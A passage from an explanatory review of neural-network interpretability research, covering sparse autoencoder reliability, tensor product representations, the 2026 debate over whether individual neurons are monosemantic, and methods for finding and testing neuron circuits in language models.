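Another check is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the activations and scored the features automatically. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens had activated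 it. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A control in which tokens had no consistent vectors scored near chance.

A possible reason is that text is already made up of distinct, infrequent items, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A feature that responds only to the token "river" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Trained models therefore contain structure that random ones lack, but a high interpretability score doesn't show that a particular feature is part of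 it.

#### Different runs, different features

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, which suggests that the features are not the network's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the random starting values. When they trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

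A more detailed study had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The dictionaries and the model were both much smaller than those Paulo and Belrose used, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

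Most features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable) or in almost none (unstable). The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic descriptions of them mentioned fragments of words far more often (39% against 11%). Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Taken together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise. Different runs seem to produce different sets of directions within that region, just as a flat surface can be described using any two perpendicular directions on it. However, the region is fairly large, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the full space.

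Better training can make the runs agree more closely. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a clear improvement for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. But agreement alone would not prove that the features are the network's own, since two runs could have the same error.

One such mistake, called absorption, may be common. It occurs when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A dictionary might contain one feature for words that begin with "a" and another for the word "apple". Since the "apple" feature can also carry the information about the first letter, the general feature may stay inactive on that word, which lowers the penalty on total strength. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against concluding from an inactive feature that the information is absent.

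### Results on practical tasks

A dictionary could still be useful even if its entries are not the network's own units. Researchers usually compare it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations with labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that classifiers built on autoencoder features sometimes beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests of a kind absent from the training data. The team decided to give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

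Autoencoder features have also given disappointing results for controlling a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss one benchmark that tested methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between the activations for two sets of texts scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap.

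The pentagon also illustrates a weakness of linear probes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that under superposition different combinations of features can produce the same activations, so a probe may fail on combinations missing from its training data. In the paper's artificial tests, autoencoders failed to recover the hidden features, while sparse coding, which searches for the best combination separately for each input, succeeded. This suggests that part of the problem lies in the autoencoder's encoder, which has to estimate the combination in a single step. It is less clear whether the slower search would help with a language model, where the true features are unknown.

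Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a linear probe when the target is known in advance. They see a stronger case for autoencoders in exploratory work, where a researcher wants a reusable list of candidate features and does not yet know what to look for.

### Roles and fillers

The account so far assumes that the meaning of an activation vector depends only on which directions are present and how strongly. This isn't quite enough for language, because if the vector for "cats chase dogs" were the sum of the vectors for its three words, "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network could have separate directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need a new direction for every combination of word and grammatical role.

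In 1987 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical scheme, the tensor product representation. Each word, or filler, has a vector, and so does each position, or role. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" is then

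cats as subject (2, 2, 1, 1) + dogs as object (1, −1, 3, −3) = (3, 1, 4, −2)

The reversed sentence gives (3, −1, 4, 2), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation. We can find the subject of the first sentence by splitting its four numbers into (3, 1) and (4, −2), taking the dot product of each pair with the subject role, and dividing each result by 2. This gives (2, 1), which is "cats".

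McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this scheme without anyone building it in. The research team, which includes Smolensky, fitted equations of the form

W(f1 ⊗ r1 + f2 ⊗ r2 + …) + b

to a network's activations. Here f and r are filler and role vectors, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b allow the result to be stretched, rotated and shifted. They then replaced the network's own vectors with those from the equation and checked whether it still gave the right answers.

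They started with small networks of four designs that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When the role was a letter's position counted from both ends, the equation's vectors worked at least 97% of the time on average for every combination of design and task. Treating the list as an unordered collection of letters failed, except for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. Roles based on the neighbouring letters did worse than positions, even though there were 729 of these roles and only 21 positions, so positions didn't fit better simply because they had more numbers to adjust.

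In their main test on a large language model, McCoy and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt in every layer, leaving only the vectors for the fixed text unchanged. The model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. To get this result, they had to design roles for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", and include information about the preceding tokens in each token's vector, as well as information about the token itself.

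They also edited the vectors directly. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. Subtracting the equation's vector for 3 in its position and adding the one for 8 should change the answer to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Replacing a filler worked almost as well when they changed only that token's own vectors, but moving an item to a new role this way worked much less well, so the structure seems to be spread over several tokens as well as over many neurons.

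These results alone don't rule out that the network stores a separate direction for each combination, because the equation is flexible enough to mimic that. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some combinations out when fitting the equation, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on them afterwards. If the network stored every combination separately, the equation couldn't predict the missing ones, and three unfamiliar letters would end up in the right places only one time in six. The equation did much better than that for nearly all the small networks. It also beat the corresponding baselines on the sentence and list representations of seven language models, and on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

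The scheme is compatible with features as directions, since each bound pair still adds its own direction to the total, but here the directions follow a rule. One experiment used 300 nouns in 12 positions, giving 3,600 pairs. An autoencoder might list these as 3,600 unrelated features, whereas the equation describes them with 312 vectors and one shared transformation.

The researchers had to propose the roles in advance, and a good fit does not show that the network uses those roles, because a richer set can reproduce a simpler one. The prompts followed fixed templates, and only one large model went through the full set of tasks. About a tenth of the edits failed, so McCoy and colleagues describe networks as approximately symbolic. Earlier studies also found that networks often make mistakes with familiar words in new positions, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it appeared only as a subject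 in training. Training may produce the orderly structure only for combinations that occur in the data. The equation describes the finished vectors, but it is still unknown how a model's neurons and attention layers produce them.

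## How much a single neuron means

Learned dictionaries became popular because single neurons had seemed too hard to interpret. The usual way to interpret a neuron is to run many images or texts through the network, collect those that activate it most, and look for something they share. For a polysemantic neuron, these examples fall into several groups with no obvious connection. In late 2026 researchers reopened the question of how common such neurons are, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as one meaning.

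### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to a description quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more in the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, another image model. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The paper attributes such mixtures to the freedom to choose different axes for the same activations, which the activation function only partly limits.

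For language models, two results from 2023 were especially discouraging. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically:

1. GPT-4 read excerpts of text together with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "this neuron activates for military related words".
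2. Given only the description and some text, GPT-4 guessed the activation on each token.
3. The description's score depended on how closely the guesses followed the real activations.

About 5,200 of the neurons, or 1.7%, were interpretable by the team's most generous measure. But a neuron might have scored low because it had no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find one, or because the description was right about when the neuron fires but too vague to predict how strongly.

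Anthropic instead changed the network, replacing the usual activation function with one called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that this substantially raised the share of neurons that people could interpret in randomised, blinded tests, with little or no loss in performance. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a follow-up that summarised each neuron in such models as a graph of the token sequences that activate it. The graphs worked well in early layers and less well in later ones.

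Some results from ordinary models were more hopeful. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The early layers spread many features over combinations of neurons, but the middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level property of the text. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reviews other work, which found neurons that detect a particular token or short phrase and neurons that regulate how confident the model's predictions are.

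These exceptions did little to change the general opinion. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues called polysemanticity widespread in *NeuronScope* and argued that a description written in one pass could not adequately capture a neuron with several meanings. That September, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* still described the neurons of language models as "densely entangled and polysemantic".

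### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He included himself in the criticism, since he had co-written the 2020 paper *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron as a mixture, and had started the 2023 OpenAI project. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

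Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes lower its activation. Any two pictures have something in common, so a shared property found afterwards is weak evidence of what a neuron detects unless it also predicts which pictures will leave the neuron inactive.

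Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The old label was therefore accurate for many of the images that activate the neuron most strongly, but it gave no way to predict the pool table. In such cases, Cammarata advises asking how one would describe the neuron without groups of nouns. He reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

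The essay also revisits the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recombined the signal to recover the car. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. If he is correct, superposition loses its original example in a real network. This would not affect the toy models with five features in two dimensions, which show only that training can produce superposition under certain conditions.

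#### Retraining the old model

InceptionV1's last layer was once the strongest reason for pessimism, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata says that flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers and that weak tools made the result look worse. He retrained the model with improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

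He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small version, one neuron covers many kinds of car. In a larger one, several neurons cover those cars between them, each responding to specific ones. Under the theory of superposition, one would instead expect the small network's neurons to combine cars with unrelated things.

The retraining experiment is good evidence that architecture matters, and the SoLU result supports that conclusion. But "easy to interpret" was Cammarata's own judgement, whereas the SoLU tests were blinded. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) is harder to reconcile with his account. It introduces a language model that keeps only the strongest neurons in each MLP active. Its neurons are highly monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one thing, with an automated interpretability score of 0.866. The paper then uses the model to trace how compression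 produces polysemanticity. In this language model, at least, having less room seems to do more than broaden each neuron's concept. The two accounts may partly differ in how they distinguish a broad concept from a mixture.

#### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. One of his examples first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step is a natural extension of the one before, but the last phrase doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated triggers.

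One neuron in a large language model at first looked even less promising. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay as saying that the decoded addresses contained "pr" words and that translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. If a network packs concepts together only because they rarely occur at the same time, knowing one of a neuron's concepts should tell us almost nothing about the others. If a neuron has grown by generalising, a chain of related steps should link its concepts, and researchers can look for that chain in copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata did this for the neurons he found hardest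 to interpret in a retrained version of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they too had spread to neighbouring concepts. He says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but this is a collection of cases, and it doesn't show how often the same search would fail on neurons chosen at random.

### The estimate of 90%

The essay's preliminary figures for modern language models come from an audit of Qwen3-32B. In that audit, about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, though many of these also responded to a few closely related things. About 7% did two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

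A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The audit treats each pole as a separate unit, which is reasonable because the two signs of a gated neuron have opposite effects on the residual stream, but this also raises the score. If 90% of poles had a single function, and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single function at each pole. Even in those neurons, the two functions could be unrelated. A researcher who counted whole neurons would call such a neuron polysemantic, while the audit would count it as two successes.

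Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". The "iy" neuron, for example, has one job if offshoots count as part of the original pattern, but at least two if a job must be a property that all the triggers share. When a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata recommends treating them as a group that belongs together. Some of his descriptions are also very specific. He describes one neuron as tracking the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Having more freedom in how to write a description makes it easier to find one that covers everything that activates a neuron.

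Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on such choices, including whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. He added the figure because early readers of the essay wanted at least a rough number, but he thinks it is more important to know why things share a neuron.

#### Weak activations

The count also depends on how strong an activation must be to be included. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Including the weak activations gives each neuron several related subjects instead of one narrow one.

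In the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata found that when he considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though he warns that the samples were small. Sometimes the tool was wrong, as when it flagged unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the next word was "boat". Weak activations are still part of the network's calculation, however, and many small contributions can add up in the residual stream, so it takes an experiment to find out whether they can be ignored.

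#### From 1.7% to 90%

thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not comparable. The 1.7% refers to whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, where a neuron counted only if a description predicted its activation token by token. The 90% refers to poles in a much later model, where a pole counts if its activations appear to have one main subject, which is a much easier requirement to meet.

Cammarata has recounted the older model, GPT-2 XL, with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The model has not changed since 2023, so the increase comes entirely from better tools and a different criterion. With a sample this size, chance alone would move the result by only about four percentage points in either direction. The larger uncertainty is whether two people applying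 the criterion independently would agree on which neurons have one main meaning.

### What happens without the weak activations

On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the experts selected for a token contain 4,096 neurons. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

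This is a small rise. If the loss had been 2.0, it would increase to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. But the loss is an average, so it can hide severe damage to a few predictions. It would rise by the same amount if 99 predictions out of 100 were unaffected and the model gave the correct token about 330 times less probability in the hundredth.

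The paper has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", which suggests that ranking by strength alone removes something useful. These activations presumably occur when both of a gated neuron's readings are negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate reading can multiply the other reading by only a small number. Readings of −1 and −3 give an activation of about 0.8, whereas readings of 1 and 3 give about 2.2. A rule that keeps the strongest activations will therefore tend to discard the double negatives first.

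The experiment shows that the model can do without most of its weak expert-neuron activations on any one token, which answers part of the objection about them. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The model needs different neurons for different tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that 92.2% of them are useless. The remaining activations may also be hard to understand, because a network could rely on very few neurons at a time and still use each of them for several unrelated purposes.

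### The same test on 23 models

The figure of 92.2% also comes from only part of one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons, and looked for the smallest share of neurons that each model had to keep on every token to stay within that limit.

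The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which are models without separate experts. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token was about 20 times as high. The other families showed the same pattern to a lesser degree:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
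|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result therefore partly supports each side of the debate. Larger models concentrate their activity in a smaller fraction of their neurons, as Cammarata's account would suggest. But explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron would mean explaining far more neurons in a larger model. The comparison is slightly unfavourable to large models because they usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute increase, for example 0.058 at a loss of 2.0 compared with 0.087 at 3.0. This could account for some of the increase in the number of neurons, but the post does not estimate how much.

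The replication also found that the original percentage depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept all the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token, and left them out of the count. Including them raises the share of active neurons kept under the original rule from 7.8% to about 18%. A shared expert of 512 neurons would give this figure, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to keep the loss within the limit.

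Neurons in mixture-of-experts models can look more selective than they are, because a part of the model called the router decides which experts process each token. If the router sends an expert mostly programming code, for example, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code even if they would respond to many other things. In two such models, the researchers replaced the router's groups of tokens with ones made by k-means, a standard method of sorting similar vectors into clusters. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which means that much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The researchers have not repeated this check on the model that Goodfire tested, and they do not assume that the result would be the same. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

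These measurements don't test what the neurons mean. The same researchers have announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% claim and invited criticism from Goodfire, but their post had no comments the day after it appeared.

### Sorting a neuron's activity into modes

Tigges and colleagues approached the question of meaning by looking beyond the texts that activate a neuron. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used the output. They then grouped activations with similar patterns of causes and effects into what they call modes. (How one traces such connections, and whether to trust them, is the subject of the next section.)

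Most neurons had either a single mode or one that affected the model much more than the others. The remaining neurons had only a few important modes. For instance, one neuron that responded mainly to Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The two words have similar endings, which makes the pairing look less arbitrary, but they don't share a meaning.

Modes offer a more objective criterion than an observer's sense of what belongs together. Two passages on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. This answers Nanda's criticism only in part, because it changes the question from whether the texts are related to whether the network processes them alike. A neuron can have one computational role and still respond to things that a person would call unrelated, and the researchers describe the similarity of the texts as secondary. The number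 of modes also depends on how different two patterns must be before the method separates them. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture.

### Can a description predict the neuron?

A convincing description of a neuron may still be wrong, so Tigges and colleagues tested whether theirs could predict anything. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and described it in ordinary language. Other models then tried to make predictions from the descriptions without seeing the neuron's activations.

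In the detection test, a judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, so the descriptions contain real information about when neurons fire. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the western United States" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones nearly as well as "Colorado" would. Passages about Utah would better test the description's precision.

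A judge with the same accuracy could also perform poorly in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 51, but only about one of them would activate the neuron.

The simulation test is more demanding and closer to OpenAI's 2023 method. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its real activations with values that another model had guessed from the description. The guessed values undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have undone. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement could remove 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean removing about 5.8.

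This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since the guesses have to be useful to the rest of the network. But it applies only to high activations, where the descriptions work best. More than a quarter of the recoverable effect is missing, and the test doesn't directly measure how errors would accumulate if one replaced thousands of neurons at once.

The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. To do this, they need a description that identifies something that drives the neuron, and a label based on an accidental feature of the top examples would probably fail. Success doesn't prove that the description is complete, because text full of references to Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron more strongly than anything in the collection without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

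Nanda's wider concern is that researchers may be able to explain some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that they have the complete picture. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that takes on a dangerous role only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. That role might not appear in separate descriptions of the two neurons, even if each description predicted its neuron's activity well.

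Descriptions of neurons are nevertheless becoming available on a large scale. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, announced in November on its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), that it had added 1.3 million community explanations and 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### Neurons compared with learned features

If neurons are as readable as Goodfire's researchers believe, methods designed to replace them should sometimes rediscover them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) reports that they do. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. The paper identifies a class of transcoder features that are "neurons in disguise": each feature's read direction, write direction and activation pattern follow those of a single neuron.

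The researchers also tested neurons directly in Gemma 3 models, keeping only the strongest activations and treating positive and negative ones separately. These activations accounted for most of the models' computation and were about as interpretable as transcoder features. Earlier comparisons had found learned features easier to interpret than neurons, which was a large part of the reason for using learned features.

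The remaining transcoder features differed between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, which measures how its output changes in response to small changes in its input, so they look less like parts of the network's own calculation. But they represented many additional interpretable concepts that did not correspond to single neurons, so even a complete set of neuron descriptions could leave out some of what a layer represents.

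## How neurons combine into circuits, and how a circuit explanation is tested

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as neurons and attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The whole exclusive-or network is one circuit, but researchers expect a circuit in a language model to be a small part of the model. They usually look for a circuit in three steps. First, they estimate how much each component contributed to an output, which is called attribution. Then they switch off the components with the highest estimated contributions, which is called ablation, to test whether those components are necessary for the output. Finally, they keep only those components and switch off the others to test whether they are sufficient.

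### What attribution and ablation measure

A common attribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. When both inputs of the exclusive-or network are 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output, h1 − 2·h2, is 0. The slopes are 1 and −2, so the scores are 2 and −2. Setting h2 to zero raises the output by 2, as its score predicts. When only one input is 1, h2 and its score are both zero, so the neurons that matter can differ from one input to the next.

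Attribution takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for every neuron, just as in training. But a slope describes only small changes. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and a + b. The sum is 2, so a small change to either neuron doesn't affect the output, and both get an attribution score of zero. Switching off either one doesn't affect the output either, because the other keeps it at 1. Only switching off both reveals that the output depends on them.

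Researchers also have to choose what replaces the activation. Zero ablation sets it to zero. But a neuron that outputs about 5 on every text works like a bias for later neurons, so zeroing it can disrupt predictions unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation, which removes only the part that varies. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two methods and found neuron circuits about equally necessary under both. The main exception was two 3-billion-parameter Llama models, where circuits found with one attribution method scored 0.36 and 0.39 for necessity under mean ablation, against 0.49 and 0.48 under zero ablation.

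### Six neurons that act after "an"

Most studies start with a task and look for the circuit that performs it. In November 2026, Igor Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, reversed this order in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They first searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, then investigated what each group does.

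1. They ran ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they scored every neuron by its activation times the slope of the log-probability of the model's preferred next token, ignoring the sign, and kept the top five neurons in each layer.
2. They linked two neurons in a graph if both made the top five together much more often than chance would predict. Two neurons that each appear on 1% of the prompts would share about 1,000 prompts by chance. The cut-off of eight standard deviations would require roughly 1,250.
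3. A standard algorithm divided the graph into tightly linked groups, which the researchers call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. They tested the communities on another ten million prompts.

After the article "an", one community of neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel. It has six neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14 of the model's 32. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's most probable next word is "essential", at 75%. Without the six neurons, the most probable word is "crucial".

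To measure such changes, Shilov and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the intact model and q(t) is its probability after the ablation, then

KL = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum running over all tokens. The result is zero if nothing changes. Raising e to the power of the KL divergence makes it easier to interpret, because this gives the average factor by which the ablation lowers the probability of the tokens that the intact model would choose. (The average is a geometric one.)

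On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", switching off the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, or a factor of about 147. Switching off six random neurons had hardly any effect on most prompts. The researchers then kept the six neurons and four "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on over a fifth of all prompts, and switched off the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same six layers. The median KL divergence was 0.053, or a factor of 1.05.

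The six neurons are sufficient only in a limited sense, since attention and the MLPs in the other 26 layers continued to work normally. The result shows that the remaining neurons in those six layers add little to this prediction. Removing every neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, which is less damage than removing the six alone. Some of the remaining neurons may therefore push the prediction towards the wrong words when the six aren't there to outweigh them.

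#### Neurons that can replace each other

None of the six neurons is necessary by itself. The researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts, with these results among others:

| Neurons kept, out of the six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
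| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can perform most of the community's function alone, yet removing it makes almost no difference if the others remain. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. As in the example of min(1, a + b), a researcher who switched off one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average from 0.05 to 7.37.

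#### How much of the model the communities cover

The search found thousands of communities. One has nine neurons that select "is" or "are" after "there", and another has 42 that take part in multiplication. A community counted as explaining the contribution of one or more layers on a prompt if it passed three tests. Switching off the community had to give a KL divergence of at least 0.7 (a factor of 2), emptying the layers concerned also had to give at least 0.7, and keeping only the community and the always-on neurons had to give at most 0.2 (a factor of 1.2). The communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. On these prompts, a small group of neurons accounts for part of the calculation, and the rest may still be unexplained.

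Some of the passes are probably accidental, because the researchers tried each community on many combinations of its layers. In a smaller search based on one million prompts, the communities covered 9.9%, while communities with shuffled members covered 2.9%. Choosing neurons by activation strength, without the slopes, did no better than shuffling. This suggests that the most strongly activated neurons on a given token often don't determine the next word, which is a reason for caution about experiments that rank neurons by activation strength alone.

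The behaviours found so far are mostly simple. According to a language model that sorted the communities found at one setting, common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 31% of the prompts explained, and retrieval and computation for 3%. The method considers only the last token of a prompt, so it misses any circuit whose neurons act on several tokens. At each setting, it also assigns every neuron to a single community, even though a neuron may belong to several circuits. Better methods could raise the coverage, but these results don't show by how much.

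### Circuits for chosen tasks

A year earlier, researchers at the AI research organisation Transluce had shown that neuron circuits can be small enough to be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also studied Llama 3.1 8B, mainly on the agreement of subjects and verbs. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". They measured the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs and judged a circuit by two numbers:

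faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

completeness = (gap without the circuit − gap with nothing) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every component under study has its average activation. If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. (The second name is confusing, as a low value means that the circuit is complete.)

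About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by examining the MLP's output, after the output matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the activations before that step were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output. This would be expected if the neurons' axes are a privileged basis and the output's axes mostly are not.

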